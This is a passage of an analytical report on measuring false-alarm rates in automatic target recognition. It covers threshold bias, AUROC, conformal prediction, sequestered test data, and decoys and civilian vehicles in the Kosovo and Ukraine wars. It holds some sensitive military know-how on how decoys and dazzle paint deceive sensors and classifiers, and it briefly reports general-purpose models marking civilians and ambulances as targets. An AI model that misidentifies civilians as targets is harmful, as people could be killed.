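Choosing the best threshold after seeing the test scores exaggerates the difference between Pd and Pfa. If 20 targets and 20 confusers receive random scores, the true difference is zero at every threshold, but the threshold chosen this way will show an average difference of 17 percentage points. With 274 independent images of each, the average is 5 points. Images of one vehicle are not independent, so the bias in a test with two or three confuser vehicles is probably larger than the number of images suggests.

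A threshold tuned on the test confusers may also fail on other vehicles. Suppose that five targets score between 0.5 and 0.9, while five bulldozer images score 0.48 or less. A threshold of 0.49 accepts every target and rejects every bulldozer image. If five trucks then score 0.65, 0.52, 0.47, 0.40 and 0.30, the same threshold accepts two of them, so the Pfa is 40 per cent for trucks even though it was zero for the bulldozer.

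Novak and colleagues followed a sounder procedure in 1993. They first set their thresholds so that the system detected every uncamouflaged target in the training data, and only then ran the clutter and the camouflaged targets through it. The reported Pd of 1.00 for uncamouflaged targets follows from that choice of thresholds and does not measure how well the system detects new targets. The Pd of 0.70 for camouflaged targets and the false-alarm counts are fairer measurements.

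Maximizing Pd − Pfa also weights the two rates equally, which rarely suits an operator when targets are scarce. For example, moving a threshold might raise Pd from 0.80 to 0.95 and Pfa from 0.01 to 0.10, increasing the difference from 0.79 to 0.85. But with one target in 1,000 chips, the share of declared targets that are real would fall from 7.4 to 0.9 per cent.

### AUROC and very low false-alarm rates

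AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it avoids the selection problem, but it gives very little weight to the low false-alarm rates that matter when targets are scarce. The region below a Pfa of 1 per cent contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so a system that finds no targets in that region can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

The AUROC of 0.952 that Flynn and colleagues report could come from either of two very different systems. One detects 95.2 per cent of targets with no false alarms, while the other detects none until Pfa reaches 4.8 per cent and then detects them all. With one target in 1,000 chips, all of the first system's declared targets would be real, compared with about 2 per cent of the second's. The ROC curve would show the difference, but with 274 confuser images, the lowest measurable Pfa above zero is 0.36 per cent.

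Researchers can try to estimate false-alarm rates too low to measure directly by fitting a smooth distribution to the scores and calculating how much of it lies above the threshold. Dudgeon warns that real data often has more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts, so a Gaussian fit can underestimate the false-alarm rate.

Assuming the wrong distribution for clutter scores can cause a large error in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the scores are Gaussian, a threshold four standard deviations above the clutter average gives about one false alarm in 31,600 chips. If they follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, the same threshold gives one in 560. Novak and colleagues faced a similar problem with their prescreener, which compares each spot's brightness with the average and spread of its surroundings. Its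 false-alarm rate would be constant for Gaussian clutter, but they note that clutter in high-resolution images is typically not Gaussian.

### False alarms per chip and per square kilometre

A Pfa needs a denominator, and a large radar scene does not supply an obvious one. Dudgeon points out that it is often hard to count the separate opportunities for a false alarm, so researchers report false alarms per unit of area instead. Novak and colleagues did this for 5 square kilometres of clutter:

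| After this stage | False alarms per km² | False alarms in 5 km² | Pd, camouflaged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 30 | About 150 | 0.82 |
| Discriminator | 3 | About 15 | 0.75 |
| Classifier | 0.3 | One or two | 0.70 |

A hundredfold reduction is impressive, but the last figure is based on only one or two false alarms. Two false alarms in 5 square kilometres are consistent with a true rate from about 0.05 to 1.4 per square kilometre.

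The table also shows how the choice of denominator changes the Pfa reported for the same system. The classifier mislabelled 14 per cent of the clutter chips it received as targets, always as armoured personnel carriers. It received about 15 chips, so this is about two false alarms. Dividing those two by the roughly 150 chips from the prescreener gives a Pfa of about 1 per cent.

The false-alarm rate per area is often easier for an operator to use. If every 10 square kilometres contains one camouflaged target, this system would on average find 0.7 real targets and raise 3 false alarms in that area, so about 19 per cent of its declared targets would be real. Searching 1,000 square kilometres would produce about 300 false alarms.

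However, the rate belongs to the terrain as much as to the system. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, notes that a rate per area requires a density of confusers. A simple conversion is:

false alarms per km² = confusers per km² × share that reach the classifier × Pfa

If an area has 20 trucks per square kilometre and 90 per cent of them reach a classifier with a Pfa of 0.1 for trucks, they cause 1.8 false alarms per square kilometre, six times the Lincoln Laboratory rate of 0.3. Novak and colleagues describe the 1993 clutter as having a moderate number of man-made objects, and their examples of such clutter are buildings and bridges. The Lincoln Laboratory rate is therefore a poor guide to a road full of trucks.

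AdaptSAPS tests only at chip level, which avoids disputes about whether a reported position matches a real target. Converting its results this way would require separate estimates of the first two quantities.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds a guarantee to any classifier, however inaccurate. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the simplest version, which works as follows for listed targets:

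1. Set aside n images of listed targets that the developers did not use in training. These are the calibration images.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the softmax probability of its true type.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the n values from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, report every type for which 1 minus the probability is no larger than that value.

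With 99 calibration images and an α of 10 per cent, the developer takes the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the system reports every type with a probability of at least 30 per cent. The earlier BMP-2 seen from an awkward angle had a probability of 49.5 per cent for each of the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, so the system reports both types, including the correct one.

The set is guaranteed to include the true type at least 90 per cent of the time, averaged over calibration sets and new images. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition.

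The system still labels the bulldozer that received a 97.6 per cent probability of being a T-72 as a T-72. This does not violate the guarantee, which never covered bulldozers. The system cannot reject anything, because the highest of its three probabilities is always at least 33.3 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent threshold.

Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, applied such sets to radar. They calibrated the confidence of neural networks on closed-set and open-set problems, using only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. They then generated sets that leave out the true target at a rate the user chooses. Flynn and colleagues add that this work uses adversarial reciprocal points learning, a relative of the reciprocal-point method described earlier. The chosen rate does not limit Pfa, because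 a confuser has no true target on the list to leave out.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how new types weaken the guarantee that a prediction set includes the true type at least 1 − α of the time. If the chance of a new type is ν, the set may include the true type as rarely as 1 − α − ν of the time, and never more often than 1 − ν. In the paper's example, half of the new objects belong to unseen types, so a set with a nominal 90 per cent guarantee includes the true type at most 50 per cent of the time.

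Their remedy adds a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for any unseen type. Whether to include it depends on a test related to the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to predict how often they will meet a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of sightings. This restores the guarantee if the past data came from the same source as the future data, including its rare types. MSTAR doesn't meet that condition, because its designers chose the vehicles and recorded hundreds of images of each. No type appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of meeting a new type is zero.

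### Conformal rejection

Other conformal methods make the decision to reject directly. They compute a p-value for each new image:

p = (1 + number of calibration images that look at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

The system rejects the image if p is no larger than α, which limits the false-rejection rate to α on average. Rainey and colleagues set the nearest-neighbour threshold in a similar way, but they reuse training images, whereas *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) calls for fitting and calibrating the detector on separate data.

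*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to guarantee a "false-alarm rate", but in that paper a false alarm means that the system flags a familiar image as new. In target recognition, that error is a false rejection.

The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images and an α of 5 per cent, there is a 44 per cent chance that the developer's set produces a true false-rejection rate above 5 per cent. *Score Combining* gives a stricter procedure that limits this chance. To reduce it to 10 per cent or less in this example, the developer would have to reject only images with a p-value of 0.02 or below.

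Dependent images weaken the guarantee further. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) deals with the same problem in sequences of states and actions, where each step depends on earlier ones, by calibrating on whole sequences instead of single steps. A developer using MSTAR could similarly calibrate on whole vehicles, for example by using the most unusual image of each tank. The release has eleven T-72s. Even if the developer used all of them for calibration and none for training, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, so the system could never reject a tank at an α of 5 per cent.

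A developer who wants to limit false alarms could reverse the method and calibrate on confusers. The system would declare a target only if the image looks more like a target than nearly all the calibration confusers do. This limits Pfa, but only for confusers exchangeable with those in the calibration set. If the developer treats each type as one observation, the smallest possible p-value with three types is 1/4. A system that must keep the false-alarm rate for new types below 25 per cent could therefore never declare a target. A limit of 5 per cent requires at least 19 types, drawn at random from those the system will encounter.

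A change of source can push the false-alarm rate above its limit even when the kind of object stays the same. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested this on email filters that should flag no more than 1 per cent of legitimate messages. One filter, calibrated on messages from the company Enron, flagged 2.1 per cent of legitimate messages from another collection. Another, calibrated on that collection, flagged 1.7 per cent of legitimate Enron messages. Three of the other combinations stayed within the limit, but calibration no longer guarantees this once the source changes. Monitoring can prompt a developer to recalibrate, but it cannot restore the guarantee while the source differs. A new radar or region poses the same risk for target recognition.

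Decoys are a harder case than confusers that resemble a tank by chance, because their makers try to produce the resemblance and keep the designs that fool the system. A threshold that rejects 99 per cent of calibration confusers could still accept every copy of one successful decoy. *ConformalGuard* does not guarantee robustness against attackers. Recalibrating on captured decoys would help only until the maker changed the design.

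### Independent evaluation and sequestered data

The MSTAR programme devoted significant resources to regular independent evaluations. In *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, written after three years of this work, Ross and Mossing (1999) described how the evaluators selected test conditions, defined performance measures and built their tools. They stress the independence of the evaluation and its link to the programme's goals. They also wanted to measure extensibility, which is broadly how well a system copes with conditions beyond its training data, and scalability, which is broadly how well it copes with a growing number of targets and conditions.

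Independence matters most for the test data. Evaluators can sequester images, withholding them from developers until the test, so that developers cannot use them to choose a threshold or to select among successive versions of a system. If 20 versions all have a true Pfa of 10 per cent, and their errors on 100 independent confuser images are unrelated, the best version will typically have a measured Pfa of about 5 per cent. Different versions usually make similar errors, so the real bias would be smaller, but it grows as developers try more versions.

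The public MSTAR images are no longer withheld from the researchers whose methods are tested on them. Wise and colleagues describe the AdaptSAPS data as "completely unsequestered", and by early 2004 AFRL had listed 150 papers that used MSTAR. Researchers have since had two more decades to learn which methods suit these vehicles. A good result on these images today is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on images that nobody had seen.

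Higdon found a further weakness in how evaluators combined test conditions. They changed one factor at a time, such as adding camouflage or placing the vehicle behind an earth bank, so they never measured the effect of both together. With three factors, this design needs four sets of conditions, while testing every combination needs eight. Higdon recommended factorial designs, which vary several factors together. Four of the eight combinations, suitably chosen, require no more testing than the old design and include some combined effects, though they cannot separate all of those from the effects of single factors. Higdon demonstrated the benefits with simulated results, not with a real recognition system. The same reasoning applies to confusers, since a system that rejects a truck in the open at a steep angle may still mistake it for a target under a tarpaulin at that angle.

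Current US guidance covers military AI in general. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and provides procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. A later Department of Defense guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems and Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. In webinar slides, CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, explains that manuals set out what is required and guidebooks set out how to do it.

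The Department of Defense office responsible for developmental testing states on its AI web page that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools for assessing them are still emerging. Testers of a target recognition system still have to decide which confusers to include, how common to make them and who sets the threshold.

Withholding whole vehicle types tests out-of-library rejection better than withholding new images of the same bulldozer and truck. Developers cannot tune to withheld images, but they already know both vehicles. A test with withheld types still needs enough of them. If a system rejects all the vehicles in a test of three secret types, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 63 per cent, the same as for three public types. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, the system would have to reject every one of 59 types that its developers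 had never seen, drawn at random from the vehicles in the area where it will operate.

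## Decoys and civilian vehicles outside the laboratory

In war, target recognition has to deal with objects that no MSTAR test includes, such as dummy guns made of logs, trucks painted in zebra stripes, and soldiers travelling in civilian cars. Field reports show what opponents try, and one well-documented mistake proves that a false-alarm rate is above zero, but the reports rarely show how high the rate is. In most documented cases, a person rather than a computer program mistook the decoy for a target.

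### How a decoy differs from a chance confuser

A bulldozer's resemblance to a tank on radar is accidental and does not improve with time. A decoy maker, by contrast, chooses which features of the target to copy and can leave out any that the opponent's sensors do not record. The maker can also observe which decoys draw fire and build more of them, so the conformal guarantees described earlier no longer hold.

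Suppose a system has a Pfa of 5 per cent for decoy designs chosen at random, and a maker tries ten unrelated designs. The chance that the system misclassifies at least one as a target is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. With 60 designs it is 95 per cent. If the maker then builds a hundred copies of a successful design, the system's Pfa for decoys in the field may be close to 100 per cent.

A decoy also needs a plausible position, which a dummy tank in the middle of a lake lacks. An observer who spots a crude decoy may search the area harder, because armies usually place decoys near real equipment. A classifier that scores one image chip at a time can use little of this evidence from a vehicle's surroundings.

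Camouflage and disruptive paint make a real target look like something else, so they cause false rejections rather than the false alarms that decoys cause.

### What optical, infrared and radar sensors record

A copy that works against one sensor may fail against another:

| Sensor | What a real vehicle shows | What a simple decoy can copy | What may give the decoy away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Outline, size, colour and shadow | Shape and paint, in wood, foam or fabric | Missing details, or no tracks on the ground |
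| Infrared camera | Warm engine and exhaust, and metal that heats and cools faster than its surroundings | A heat source in roughly the right place | Temperatures that do not change as a vehicle's would |
| Imaging radar | Bright points from metal plates and corners, and a radar shadow | Strong echoes from metal reflectors | Bright points with the wrong spacing, or that change wrongly with azimuth |

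Wood and plastic reflect radar weakly or let it through, so a log that looks like a gun barrel to a pilot may produce only a faint radar echo. A metal corner reflector returns a strong echo and can produce a bright spot that gets past a prescreener, but at MSTAR's resolution a classifier can compare the pattern of bright points with that of a tank. To match that pattern from every direction, a decoy maker would have to copy much of the tank's metal structure. A radar with coarser resolution shows less detail and should be easier to deceive.

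A system with several sensors can check whether they agree. An object with the outline of a tank but no warm parts could be a decoy or a real tank that has been parked overnight. A rule that rejects every cold object with that outline would therefore reject some real tanks.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to try to stop Serbian forces' violence against Kosovo Albanians. *Disjointed War*, a 2002 RAND study, explains that pilots had to positively identify their targets and generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid air defences. The decoys therefore deceived people, and their success is not evidence of how automatic recognition would perform against them.

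Serbian forces made decoys from simple materials. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes imitation weapons made from logs on lorry wheels and a fake bridge made of plastic sheeting. In an NDU Press account (2019), a US pilot recalls that decoys became more common as the war went on. This suggests that the Serbs thought decoys were worthwhile, but it does not show how often they worked.

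After the war, a NATO team investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the results:

| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found at the site | 26 |
| Hit supported by other evidence | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another strike | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Excluding duplicates, nine of the 162 strikes (5.6 per cent) hit decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 43 per cent. Across all types of mobile target, the investigators identified 25 strikes on decoys among nearly 2,000 pilot reports.

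Even the 67 supported hits may include decoys. Castle notes that the team needed only one more source to validate a pilot's report, such as cockpit video or a sighting by a forward air controller. A decoy that fooled the pilot might also look real on the video. NATO also cited tracks showing where the Serbs had dragged damaged tanks away, but according to *Disjointed War*, another team that visited almost all the reported sites found no drag marks.

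The published totals differ enormously. *Disjointed War* compares three sets of figures, which do not all count the same thing. The first two count vehicles that NATO reported hitting, while *Newsweek* drew on a draft report about destroyed equipment found on the ground:

| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
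| US Department of Defense, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO's military command, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Part of the gap comes from the definition of a tank. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* explains that the 26 destroyed "tanks" were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which pilots would have reported as tanks. Both kinds of vehicle were legitimate targets for the pilots, but in the three-target MSTAR test, where the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer is a confuser, mistaking a self-propelled gun for a tank would count as a false alarm.

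The figure of 93 is also in dispute. According to a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the investigators could make a case for only 77 tank hits, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 apparent repeat strikes as separate ones. Fisk (1999), in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, reports that NATO officers counted 250 undamaged tanks leaving Kosovo in the first stage of the withdrawal. Many tanks therefore survived, but the count does not show whether decoys saved them, because cloud, forest and restrictions on bombing near civilians also protected them.

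### Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

Both sides in Ukraine use drones with some image recognition, but a person often still picks the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russia's Tyuvik attack drone, whose developers say it can strike autonomously after an operator has determined the target. If an operator sends such a drone at a dummy tank, the operator has mistaken the dummy for a real tank, and the software may have tracked the chosen object correctly until impact.

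Russia's decoy drones are the clearest case of large-scale use. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two models, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes them look similar to armed Shahed drones on radar. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in attacks on Ukraine.

That proportion differs from the false-alarm rate (Pfa), which is the share of decoys that the defence treats as armed. Suppose an attack has 50 armed drones and 50 decoys. A defence that fires one interceptor at every drone has a Pfa of 100 per cent and uses half of those interceptors on decoys. If it ignores half the decoys, its Pfa falls to 50 per cent, but a third of the interceptors it fires still go to decoys. A commander may also choose to fire at a probable decoy because an armed drone that got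 through could do too much damage. Maurin does not establish whether people or software classified the drones in these attacks.

Even a poor decoy can be useful when it costs much less than the interceptor used against it. Maurin puts the cost of the Russian decoys at under $10,000 and that of Western surface-to-air interceptors at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If a decoy costs $10,000 and an interceptor $500,000, the defender spends more than the attacker whenever more than one decoy in 50 draws an interceptor, so even a Pfa of 3 per cent could be expensive. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so the attacker would spend more even if every $10,000 decoy drew one.

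Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk, also describes a deception whose effect he saw himself. In January 2025 he made a false radio call from a command post, pretending to be in a trench that his unit might no longer have held. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench. People, rather than automated classifiers, intercepted the call and reacted to it. Maurin now runs a company that develops decoys, but he says he is proposing that they would affect automated classifiers and has not observed it.

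Dazzle paint on trucks is aimed more directly at software. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over most of their surfaces, including the tyres. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the paint makes the trucks unlike the classifier's training images. This is a covariate shift, because the truck's appearance has changed but it is still a truck. If a system designed to reject unfamiliar images rejected the truck, the paint would have achieved its purpose even though the system was working as intended.

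Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, since developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, reports that Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology organisation, keeps adapting. Newdick points out that the paint could become a liability because few other objects on the battlefield have such stripes. Developers could train a drone to look for them, though they would have to retrain it if the pattern changed.

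Nobody has published evidence that the zebra paint saved a truck. A Russian military channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) doubted that it would affect the software in current attack drones. A commentator in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thinks the effect depends on the sensors, the algorithms and whether the drone also has a thermal camera. The paint may hardly change how a truck appears in a thermal image.

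The evidence is slightly better for the tyres that Russia began laying on the wings of its bombers in 2023, because a military official has described their effect on recognition software. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing an aircraft with tyres on its wings. But Moore did not name the models or say how many images they got wrong, and the failure is a false rejection of a real aircraft, not a false alarm.

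Reports of dummy soldiers provide even weaker evidence. The headline of Miller (2026), *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, refers to Ukrainian drones, but the summary discusses what Russian AI systems could mistake for a soldier. Neither describes a case in which software made such a mistake.

### Public trials of recognition software

Neither DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, nor any test office or defence laboratory appears to have published a trial measuring how often automatic recognition accepted physical decoys as targets. The MSTAR experiments include a civilian-type truck and a bulldozer but no decoys, and the camouflaged vehicles in the 1993 Lincoln Laboratory test were real targets.

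After Serbian and Bosnian forces covered T-55 tanks with netting and rubber conveyor belts, US researchers camouflaged three American vehicles and recorded them with a long-wave thermal camera at various distances. This published trial tested a related problem, how well a covering hides a vehicle's heat, but not whether software can tell a tank from a dummy.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an overconfident experimental US system whose true success rate was more like 25 per cent. The article attributes part of the wider difficulty to a shortage of training images, since foreign missile launchers are much harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians. It does not separate false alarms from other errors or discuss decoys.

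A useful trial would put real vehicles, decoys and civilian trucks in the same terrain and record the software's decision for each from several directions. Testers would need many decoy designs, because a system that rejects all ten designs in a trial could still accept up to 26 per cent of other designs as targets, at the 95 per cent limit given earlier. They could then show the results to the decoy makers, let them change their designs, and run the trial again. A rise in Pfa from 5 to 40 per cent between rounds, for example, would be better evidence of performance against an active opponent than either figure alone.

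The trial should also include sensors that the decoys were not designed to fool. The earlier comparison of infrared and radar benchmarks showed that a good result with one sensor may not hold for another.

### Civilian vehicles

A strike on a civilian vehicle can have several causes, only some of which are recognition errors. The software may misclassify a tractor as an armoured vehicle. An operator may make the same mistake when viewing the software's output. Or both may correctly identify a civilian truck, but the operator may be wrong about who is using it.

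During the Kosovo war, on 14 April 1999, NATO pilots mistook refugees travelling with tractors and trailers near Djakovica for a military convoy and bombed them, killing about 70 people. *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* notes that NATO used a higher share of precision-guided weapons than had been used in any earlier major campaign. Precision guidance helps a weapon hit the chosen target, but does not correct a mistake about what the target is.

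The pilot's account from NDU Press describes the reverse problem. Serbian forces drove civilian vehicles from village to village to carry out ethnic cleansing, and NATO's rules prohibited attacks on those vehicles. A classifier that labelled them as civilian cars would have been correct, but it could not have determined who was inside. If developers added such cars to the target list, the system would also classify identical cars carrying fleeing people as targets.

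Outdated intelligence is a different kind of error. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes the AI-enabled targeting system used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). If the school was hit because an old record listed it as a military building, a better rejection score for vehicles would not have prevented the strike.

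No public investigation appears to have traced a strike on a civilian vehicle to an AI-guided drone's own misidentification. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because investigators would need the drone's images, the label and score its software computed, and a record of what the operator did, and armed forces seldom release any of these. Vals AI tested general-purpose models, which are not built for target recognition, and found in November 2026 that some marked civilians and ambulances as targets in drone footage. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) covers the company's report.

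### Why field reports rarely yield a rate

Field reports usually lack the denominator of a Pfa, the number of confusers examined. The Kosovo investigators found nine decoys among the reported tank strikes, but nobody knows how many decoys the pilots examined but did not strike, because a pilot who recognizes a decoy and flies on usually leaves no record. Nine errors would give a Pfa of 50 per cent if the pilots examined 18 decoys, but 1 per cent if they examined 900.

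Secrecy also distorts the count of decoys struck. An army that admits to bombing decoys encourages its opponent to build more. The opponent has a reason to keep quiet about a successful design, since publicity would help the other side train against it. Published drone footage tends to show successful strikes, and a decoy that burns convincingly may appear in it as a destroyed tank.

Both sides also gain from exaggeration. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) compares NATO's figures for Kosovo with Serbian claims. NATO counted 93 successful strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns and lost two aircraft, while the Serbian claims were that only 13 tanks were lost and 47 NATO aircraft were shot down. An analyst cannot average such claims, because the two sides have known reasons to err in opposite directions and nobody knows how large the errors are.

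Software could make the counting easier because it can log every object it scores. Suppose a drone system examines 100 military and 4,900 civilian vehicles. It declares 100 targets, and investigators later establish that 60 were military and 40 civilian. The Pfa is 40/4,900, or 0.8 per cent, although 40 per cent of the declared targets were civilian. News reports might describe the 40 errors, but only the log would show the 4,860 civilian vehicles the system correctly rejected. Without the log, investigators could not use the 40 errors to distinguish this system from one that examined 80 civilian vehicles and accepted half of them.
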